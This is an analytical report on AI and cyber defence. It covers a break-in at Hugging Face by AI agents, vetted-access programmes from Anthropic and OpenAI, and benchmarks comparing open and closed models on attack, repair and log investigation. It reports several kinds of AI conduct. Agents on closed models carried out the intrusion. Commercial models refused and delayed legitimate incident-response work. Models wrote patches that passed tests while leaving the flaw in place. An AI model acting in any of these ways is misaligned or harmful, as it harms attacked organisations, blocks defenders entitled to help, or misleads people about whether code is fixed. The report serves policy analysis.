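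Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it had chips, engineers who run models professionally, and a catalogue full of alternative models. Most hospitals and school districts have none of these. In the comments on the company's disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-weight model would be enough for smaller organisations, or whether they were "flapping in the breeze" without an eight-chip server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2.

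Four Sparks have just enough memory for the compressed model, which needs 465 of their 512 gigabytes. Speed is the likelier problem. If they ran at 10 tokens per second, they would take six days to process the 5.3 million tokens in the example above, and the attack would be over by then. That might still be acceptable for an investigation afterwards. Hugging Face could answer the reader's question by running a small model over the same logs and comparing its timeline with GLM-5.2's. The comparison would be more informative for small defenders than anything published so far.

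The attackers were unusual too. They were agents running on closed models that their developer was testing without the usual safeguards, so restricting open weights would not have prevented the break-in. The case doesn't show that open weights are safe to publish, because it offers no evidence on how often criminals use open models or how much they gain from them. The agents were also fairly careful. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that they issued destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result. A criminal who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom would have left the responders much less time to read logs, and probably fewer logs.

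The incident shows only that an open model was better than a closed model that refused to help. Nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model that a provider had opened up to vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had already belonged to OpenAI's programme in early July, its team might have analysed the attack at least as quickly with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the logs and credentials would have gone to OpenAI.

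## Vetted access as an alternative to open release

After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted users a model that refuses fewer requests. Such programmes fall between publishing a model's weights and selling everyone the same heavily filtered service. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, checks who its users are, and relaxes the safeguards for those it believes are defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI both built large programmes of this kind in 2026.

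### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, it did not want to sell openly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

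Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the new members are in more than 15 countries and work in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

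Later that month the US government used export-control powers to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and to Fable 5, its more heavily safeguarded public version. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders but kept Fable 5 restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The clearance covered select American organisations (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*), so members abroad apparently had to wait longer.

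In August Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's ability without direct access to the model. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a finished product such as a patch. This is probably true, although a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. The service is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source library into their own repository.

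### Three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. Todd describes the new programme's three tiers in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to intrusions, taking malware apart, confirming that a flaw is real |
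| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also authorised test attacks, but not ransomware or physical damage |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government, and existing Glasswing members | Testing power grids, telecom networks, flight systems and bank transfers, with the fewest blocks |

Members in every tier get the same models, and only the safeguards differ. The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without the cyber and biology safeguards. Vetted users therefore get fewer refusals from an equally capable model.

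Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. For ordinary users, the safeguards stopped the model at the first prompt every time. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same rate as with no safeguards. Once an organisation has Red Team Access, little besides its own honesty and Anthropic's monitoring prevents it from using the model for an ordinary network attack. Anthropic therefore has to choose these members well and make sure that nobody steals their accounts. Defense Access members have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

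Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove who they are, describe their security work and accept that Anthropic will keep records of their use. Anthropic may refuse an organisation that might pass the capability on, whose government could compel it to hand over access, or whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

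OpenAI started two months before Anthropic and admitted far more people. Its February announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from an attacker or a defender, so OpenAI also considers who sends it. Individuals verify their identity on a web page, companies apply for whole teams through a sales representative, and researchers who need the most permissive models can ask for an invitation.

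In April OpenAI added tiers to the programme and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest one. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.4 further for defensive work. It answers questions about malware and exploits that the standard model refuses, and it can examine a compiled program without the source code. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and describes the model as weaker than Mythos at finding new flaws. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names members that are mostly large banks, such as Citi and Goldman Sachs, and security companies. OpenAI also gave the American and British government AI testing institutes access to evaluate the model.

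The two programmes began with different admission criteria but have since become more alike. Anthropic's Defense Access now accepts individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. OpenAI had been admitting hundreds of teams since April but did not give Hugging Face a place until after the attack.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software. It pays six outside security firms to check some of the findings, then reports them privately to the volunteers and companies that maintain the code. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed these totals on 2 November.

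| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them are mistaken.

The security company VulnCheck reached a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity's own post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early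 September.

The ledger's count of 217 repairs is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the dashboard's count of 629 also includes repairs that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported 421 repairs on the dashboard in September. The dashboard's count rose by 208 after that, while the ledger's rose by 15. Garrity also treats the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its products.

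The backlog is large even by the higher count. On 22 May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 repairs, according to a passage quoted by Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list for security developers. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, if all were real.

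Many of the vulnerabilities that AI models report aren't real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, while nine still awaited assessment. The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Volunteers spend time on wrong or inflated reports that they could have spent on real flaws.

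Organisations with paid staff seem to cope better. In a survey, Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them rated critical or high. Todd notes that only some partners answered and that fewer than half of those disclosed how many they had patched. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. None of this work appears in the public ledger, so Glasswing has certainly led to more than 629 repairs, but nobody outside the partner companies can say how many more.

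Maintainers also seem more willing to act on reports they can trust. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, in which it tests each finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, though KIberblick may have picked responsive projects.

Better models could eventually write the repairs too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, under the looser safeguards of the two vetted programmes, to repair six complex, high-impact flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The researchers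 chose hard cases, and stronger models have come out since, so the result is probably too pessimistic for December 2026. Even so, somebody who knows the code still has to review each patch.

Finding and repairing flaws in shared software is therefore limited more by repair capacity than by access to models. Admitting ten times as many users or publishing Mythos's weights would mostly lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Anthropic calls checking, disclosing and patching the bottleneck, and in August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects with this work.

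Responding to an attack is a different problem, because an organisation needs access most during an incident, when it has the least time to apply. Hugging Face's staff had the logs and were ready to work, but the commercial models' refusals delayed them.

### Who is left out

Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East argues that the American companies offer their best cyber models only to listed organisations, but can't predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face was neither a security company nor an operator of critical infrastructure, so nobody had put it on a list. OpenAI's agents targeted it for the data it stored. Any organisation with an internet connection could become a target.

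Anthropic's October tiers address part of this criticism, since a regional hospital or a town's water company can now apply. But an applicant may wait up to seven business days for a decision. If Hugging Face had applied under those rules on Thursday 9 July, when the attack began, it might not have had an answer until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Vetted access protects organisations that apply in advance, and many organisations won't do so because they don't think of themselves as defenders.

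Yadav also complains that these programmes barely reach poorer countries. Most of the developing world has no route into Glasswing, he writes, and a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on publicly available tools. However, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted a small number of Indian organisations, without naming them. Defense Access is also open to applicants abroad in principle. But applicants must document their identity to an American company's satisfaction and meet its security requirements, which is harder for a clinic in Kampala than for a bank in Frankfurt. Anthropic may also refuse applicants because of the country they operate in.

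The benefits could still spread beyond the members, because a repaired Linux kernel protects that clinic as well as the bank, but only if members are allowed to talk about what they find. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained to Anthropic in May that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic changed its disclosure policy amid this pressure, according to Quartz (2026).

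In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had approved for access by then.

### Buying time

The developers' main reply is that restricted access is temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI had made the same argument in February, predicting that capable open-weight models would arrive soon and saying that defenders should get its best models first. On this view, a few hundred organisations with a head start can repair the software that everyone uses before attackers get an equivalent tool.

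IAPS, the think tank that studied location checks for chips, had worked out a version of this policy before either programme existed. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls it "differential access". Developers can promote wide access, manage access, or deny it by default, with stricter treatment for more dangerous capabilities. The paper recommends putting defenders first even under the strictest approach, so that they can prepare for attackers who get similar tools. Glasswing began close to the strict end, when Anthropic refused to sell the model to the public and made a short list of exceptions. OpenAI's programme was nearer the middle, and Anthropic's October tiers moved in the same direction.

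Vetted access gives defenders a head start, which helps only to the extent that they fix flaws before others get an equally capable model. The flaws that maintainers have fixed since April will stay fixed whoever gets a Mythos-class model next year, which is a real gain. But thousands of reported flaws remain open, and even after a flaw is fixed, people running an old version of the program are exposed until they update. If an open model of equal skill appeared in the spring, its users could look for the same flaws in the same public code. Until then, defenders without vetted access have to work with weaker tools.

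VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers have exploited two of them. The low number is reassuring, but few attackers had a comparable model during that period.

### The account and the chip

Vetted access and chip controls both limit who gets a capability, one through accounts and the other through hardware. Under the November remote-access rule, data centres are supposed to know which companies rent their chips, just as developers running vetted programmes are supposed to know who uses their models. Anthropic's grounds for refusing access, such as diversion and pressure from a foreign government, resemble those used in export licensing. The Commerce Department, which licenses chips, also decided in June which accounts could regain access to Mythos 5.

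As the Hugging Face case showed, a developer can learn more from a user's account than from a chip. The developer can also act on what it learns, for instance by cutting off a single user who starts asking about someone else's network. But a chip control applies to any model the chip's owner runs, while a vetted account covers only one company's models.

Vetted access is still easier to combine with strict chip controls than open release is. The model runs in the developer's data centres, so the Malaysian hospital that would need a licence for thirteen H100s needs only an account and an internet connection. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the 5.3 million tokens estimated earlier for Hugging Face's log analysis would cost about $212, plus a charge for the logs the model reads. Nobody has to design an exemption for small clusters so that such a hospital can defend itself,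 or check where its chips are.

Vetted access also benefits from chip controls. Vetted defenders have an advantage only until somebody publishes an equally capable model, and that advantage lasts longer if the controls slow the Chinese laboratories most likely to publish one.

A hardware pause is the exception, because withholding the weekly signature in Buterin's proposal would stop the data centres and cut off every vetted user at once. But under MIRI's draft treaty, vetted access to existing models could continue.

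### What vetted users give up

Vetted defenders depend on the developer and its government for access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a grant, and the June suspension took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing members who had done nothing wrong. A hospital that had downloaded an open model would have kept it. OpenAI called its February pilot an effort at "defensive acceleration", which is Buterin's phrase. His version is also meant to be decentralised, but under vetted access two companies decide who counts as a defender.

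Privacy is the other large loss. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations, and it plans to let eligible customers store that data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI may also require users in its top tier to accept data retention. The Next Web warns that anyone who stole such logs could find unrepaired flaws across many organisations. This risk is serious because the logs would be most detailed for the organisations with the most to protect.

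Members also can't inspect or adapt the weights or run the model on an isolated network, and they may not freely build on it. Anthropic has opened applications for services in which a member's staff use the model on a customer's behalf, but not yet for products that customers operate themselves. A small security firm therefore can't sell hospitals a scanner built on its vetted access.

These losses matter less for work on open-source code. The code is already public, so a maintainer who sends it to Anthropic reveals little except which flaws the model finds. Sending the logs of a break-in reveals more, so a defender could sensibly use a vetted-access model to search public code and an open model to read its own logs, if the open model is good enough.

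## Testing whether defensive cyber ability can be separated from offensive ability

Publishing a model for defenders would be an easier decision if the model could be good at defence and bad at attack. Most public tests of AI in cybersecurity measure offensive ability. They show how far open models trail closed ones, but provide much less evidence about whether defensive ability can be separated from offensive ability.

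### How far open models trail

The most careful measurement of the lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released earlier.

AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or breaking into a web application. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

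AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

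AISI puts the lag for open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those of January to September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Chip controls aimed at clusters of hundreds of chips would not stop anyone from renting $46 of computing.

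The institute lists several limits. It didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the ranges as weaker evidence. A stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The comparison also doesn't show whether open models would repeat the jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

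Later tests show that open models have caught up with at least some of that progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, which were tested with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

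Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3% for K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was again about five months. On this measure, an open model caught up faster than Anthropic had predicted in June, when it said other companies would need six to twelve months to match Mythos.

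Epoch AI's index of cyber tests gives a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the top open model on the index, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

When closed models improve fast, an open model only months behind can be much less capable. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run, also with their safeguards off.

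### A contest that rewarded repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest test of repair so far, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams had about 143 hours to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in the programs. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a working patch, and late submissions lost as much as half their value.

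Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, or 68% of all those planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 11 of which the teams repaired. CyberScoop noted that all of these repairs were in Java programs and none in C. In *SoK*, a later analysis of the contest data, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs. The teams then competed for extra prizes by searching important open-source software, and had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

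To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. The traditional method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until something breaks. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the contest programs, it triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams' systems triggered 22 that the fuzzer had missed, mainly because language models could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw. Triggering one of these flaws required a valid PDF file containing a particular kind of form, which random changes would almost never produce.

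Repair in the contest depended heavily on this attacking skill. The systems built most of their patches around an input that triggered the flaw, and used the same input to check that the patch worked. Four flaws in a PDF library went unrepaired because no system triggered them. Three teams also tried to write patches without a triggering input, but limited how many they submitted because the risk of error was higher. A model that couldn't find and trigger flaws would therefore be a poor tool for repairing software that nobody has examined yet.

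Repair also requires knowing what the program is supposed to do, a skill attackers can do without. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the triggering inputs for all 63 flaws. For 53 of them, it wrote patches that passed every automatic check, but two human reviewers found that 20 of those patches were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and another changed how an image library converted colours, so pictures came out with wrong colours at the edges. Attackers get an immediate signal when an attack works, whereas repairers get no comparable signal that the rest of the program still behaves correctly.

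DARPA required the teams to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, found 28 flaws and repaired 19 using only cheaper models without extended reasoning, and it released a version that individuals can run. But the published systems mostly call commercial models over the internet, so a volunteer can usually download everything except the model. Two teams fine-tuned open models, and only one used them in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that the rules gave teams little reason to invest in open models, and they recommend a separate contest track for them.

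### Scoring attack and repair separately

Other benchmarks score attack and repair separately. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. Each flaw has three tasks. In the detection task, an agent must find a flaw in the code and demonstrate it. In the exploit task, it receives a description of the flaw and must carry out a particular attack. In the repair task, it receives a similar description and must fix the code.

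For example, any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. The exploit is to log in as a user and delete another organisation's project. The repair adds a short condition to one line so that the database deletes a project only if it belongs to the user's organisation. Both the exploit and the repair are easy once somebody has noticed the missing check.

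The benchmark's results for early 2025 models fit this pattern. OpenAI's coding agent, running its o3 model, detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 47.5% and repaired 90%. A benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, gave a similar result. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites a 90.2% repair score for GPT-5.2 when the model was told which mechanism was broken, while the best agent at detection, running the newer Opus 4.6, earned 47.5% of the available points. The hard step is finding the flaw, which both attackers and defenders have to do.

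These repair scores are probably too high. BountyBench accepts a patch if the known attack stops working and the program still passes its tests. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches met roughly the same standard but were still wrong. If the same proportion of BountyBench patches failed human review, the 90% score would fall to about 56%. The stricter test by Mierczuk and colleagues also suggests that the scores are too high.

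BountyBench also shows how much the software around a model matters. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 57.5% of the flaws and repaired 87.5% when it ran inside Claude Code, which has tools for reading and editing code. Inside a simpler agent that only issued system commands, the same model with extended reasoning exploited 67.5% but repaired at most 60%. Developers can therefore build a product that is better at repair than attack without changing the model's weights, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can just as easily run the model in software built for attack.

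Defensive and offensive ability may be easier to separate in the stages after the crash. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores a model on how far it gets from triggering a flaw towards running any code on the victim's machine. A defender mostly needs the lower stages, to confirm that a flaw is real and test a repair, while an attacker needs the top one. In the joint government test, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached the top stage, which the best closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Whatever the cause, Kimi K3 was for a while better at the defender's part of this skill than the attacker's. The jump in K3.1 Pro's exploit score three months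 later suggests that such a gap doesn't last unless a developer works to keep it.

### Investigating an intrusion

Repairing code is only part of a defender's job. In July, Hugging Face needed to reconstruct an attack from its records, and that skill looks easier to separate from offensive ability than code repair does.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the same models on offensive and defensive tasks. For attack, they used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges in which the model must break into something and retrieve a hidden code. For defence, they used 31 questions from a public training exercise by the software company Splunk, in which an analyst searches a fictional company's logs to trace a defaced website and a ransomware infection. They ran every challenge and question three times.

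| Model | Attack challenges solved | Investigation points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, verified account | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash (open, small) | 25.6% | 38.4% |

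The low attack scores of Fable 5 and the ordinary Sol account come from refusals. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack challenges and Sol refused 106, but Sol refused none of the 93 investigation attempts and Fable 5 refused only five. A developer's filters can therefore separate the two kinds of work fairly well, at least in a controlled exercise. They worked less well for Hugging Face's responders, presumably because the responders were submitting live malicious code. Separation that relies on these filters also disappears once someone publishes the model's weights.

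Without filters, the two abilities mostly rise together. Across the 13 models that had the same spending limit on the attack challenges and refused few or none of them (using the verified accounts for GPT-5.6), scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from weak models scoring poorly on both tests. Among the ten models that solved more than 70% of the attack challenges, the correlation is 0.36. Opus 4.8 was the best investigator but ranked seventh of these ten on the attack challenges.

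A larger budget also helped attackers more than investigators. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the attack challenges with $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10, because a model that fails to break in can keep trying. On the investigation questions, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 scored higher with about six tool calls per question than V4 Flash did with nearly 50. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigators need to look in the right place more than they need computing power.

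The investigation scores should be treated with caution because the Splunk exercise dates from 2017 and its answers are probably in the models' training data. When the researchers supplied the questions without the logs, Opus 4.8 and Sol still earned about half the points, while Fable 5 earned 14.6%. The researchers published no such check for the open models. They also advise against attributing the whole change in Sol's scores to account verification, since the two sets of runs took place at different times.

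This exercise leaves out the volume of data that real security teams face. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an automated defence system, notes that raw logs arrive faster than current language models can read them. The system therefore handles known threats with fixed rules and saves the language models for cases that need interpretation. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) takes a similar approach for very large companies, where human analysts' attention is the scarce resource. A small neural network scores each new program in under 50 milliseconds, fixed rules combine the warnings, and a language model comes in only at the end, with limited authority. Much detection thus depends on software that has little use in an attack and that anyone could publish without much worry.

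### Small security models

Small models trained for one defensive job are the closest thing to a purely defensive release. One of the best known is Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco released in April 2025 after further training Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on a large collection of security texts. Cisco reported that it matched the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on some tests of security knowledge. Those two comparison models are long out of date, so the result shows only that specialising let a small model match a general one nearly nine times its size on those tests.

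An eight-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on the graphics card in Buterin's laptop. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it takes up 4 gigabytes, so a school district could run it on a computer it already owns. Every exemption for small clusters would cover that computer, and Buterin's hardware pause would not shut it down.

*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes an even narrower model, which writes detection rules. A detection rule is a short description of the log entries that should raise an alarm, such as one showing that an office program started a command window. Ordinary software checks every log entry against the rule, so the model runs only when somebody writes or revises a rule. The developers designed it for local use on isolated networks, particularly military ones, where cloud services often can't be used.

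Specialised models have little to offer when the job is open-ended. In the log investigation test, GLM 4.7 Flash, which is small enough for a good desktop computer, earned 38.4% of the points, while GLM-5.2 earned 68.2%. That partly answers the reader who asked Hugging Face whether a 27-billion-weight model would do for smaller organisations. It would probably help with sorting alerts and explaining individual commands, but an organisation that relied on it to reconstruct a whole intrusion would miss a lot. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller closed model, earned 75.2% of the investigation points but only 29.1% on the attack challenges. Mini had a lower spending limit on the attack challenges, but the higher limit gained the other models at most 19 points, so Mini does seem to lean towards defence. Someone could probably train an open model with the same leaning, although nobody has checked how much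 of Mini's score came from memory.

### Who gains when both sides have the tool

If the abilities can't be fully separated, and attackers and defenders end up with the same model, defenders have the advantage that repairs last. But each repair also shows attackers where to look on machines that haven't installed it. *Sigma-Hunter* cites earlier work by Fang and colleagues, whose agents exploited published flaws like these on their own.

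A simple model shows when each consideration wins. Suppose defenders start using a new tool some months before attackers get one as good, a maintainer releases the repair *R* days after the defenders start, and machines install it at random times, after *D* days on average. At day *t*, the share of machines still exposed is

$$E(t) = e^{-(t-R)/D}$$

for any *t* later than *R*. The table assumes that repairs take 60 days and uses both ends of AISI's range for the head start. The installation times are only illustrative.

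| Average time to install | Exposed after a 4-month head start | Exposed after a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as for a browser that updates itself | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 days, as for a company's servers | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 year, as for some industrial equipment | 84% | 66% |

Defenders do well where updates are quick, even with a short head start. They do badly with industrial equipment, which is updated slowly, however long the head start is. The length of the head start matters most for systems in between, such as company servers. Chip controls could help there, since a few more months before an equivalent open model appears would protect many of those servers. The calculation assumes that somebody releases a fix. Nobody has yet released one for most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects, and no head start helps with those.

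The case for sharing the tools widely is strongest for code that hasn't been released. Many of the challenges in DARPA's contest required the systems to find the flaw in a recent change to a program, and these accounted for 15 of the 22 flaws that the teams triggered and the fuzzer missed. A developer who checks each change this way fixes flaws before release, and so doesn't have to race attackers to patch them. An open model lets volunteers afford these checks without having to be vetted.

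Defenders also gain more if they find the same flaws as the attackers, because repairing other flaws leaves the ones the attackers found open. There is little evidence on how often both sides find the same flaws. In DARPA's contest, a program's maintainers independently found and repaired one of the 18 real flaws at about the same time as the teams. Two people running the same model on the same code will probably find the same flaws more often than that, so defenders have a reason to use the open models that criminals are likely to use, even when a better closed model is available.

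An openly released model helps attackers most against organisations that could get the same model but have nobody to run it. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, and the two government institutes concluded from that run that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had initial access. The owners of such networks could in theory run the model against themselves and fix what it finds. A school district with one overworked technician won't do this, so publishing the model leaves it worse off.

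VulnCheck's count suggests that attackers have so far exploited very few of the flaws that Anthropic's models found, but attackers had no open model of comparable skill until K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November. The figures for the first half of 2027 will be a much better test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, expected the balance between offence and defence to change as the gap between controlled and openly available frontier models narrowed.

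Some developers already use the balance between attack and defence to rate the risk of their own models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model a "Limited" cyber rating if it neither materially shifts that balance nor adds a material threat compared with similar open-weight models. The standard is sensible, but the report applies it using 50 attack challenges, which can't show a shift in the balance because they don't measure defence. Because each model is compared with existing open ones, every release by a competitor also makes the next one easier to justify.

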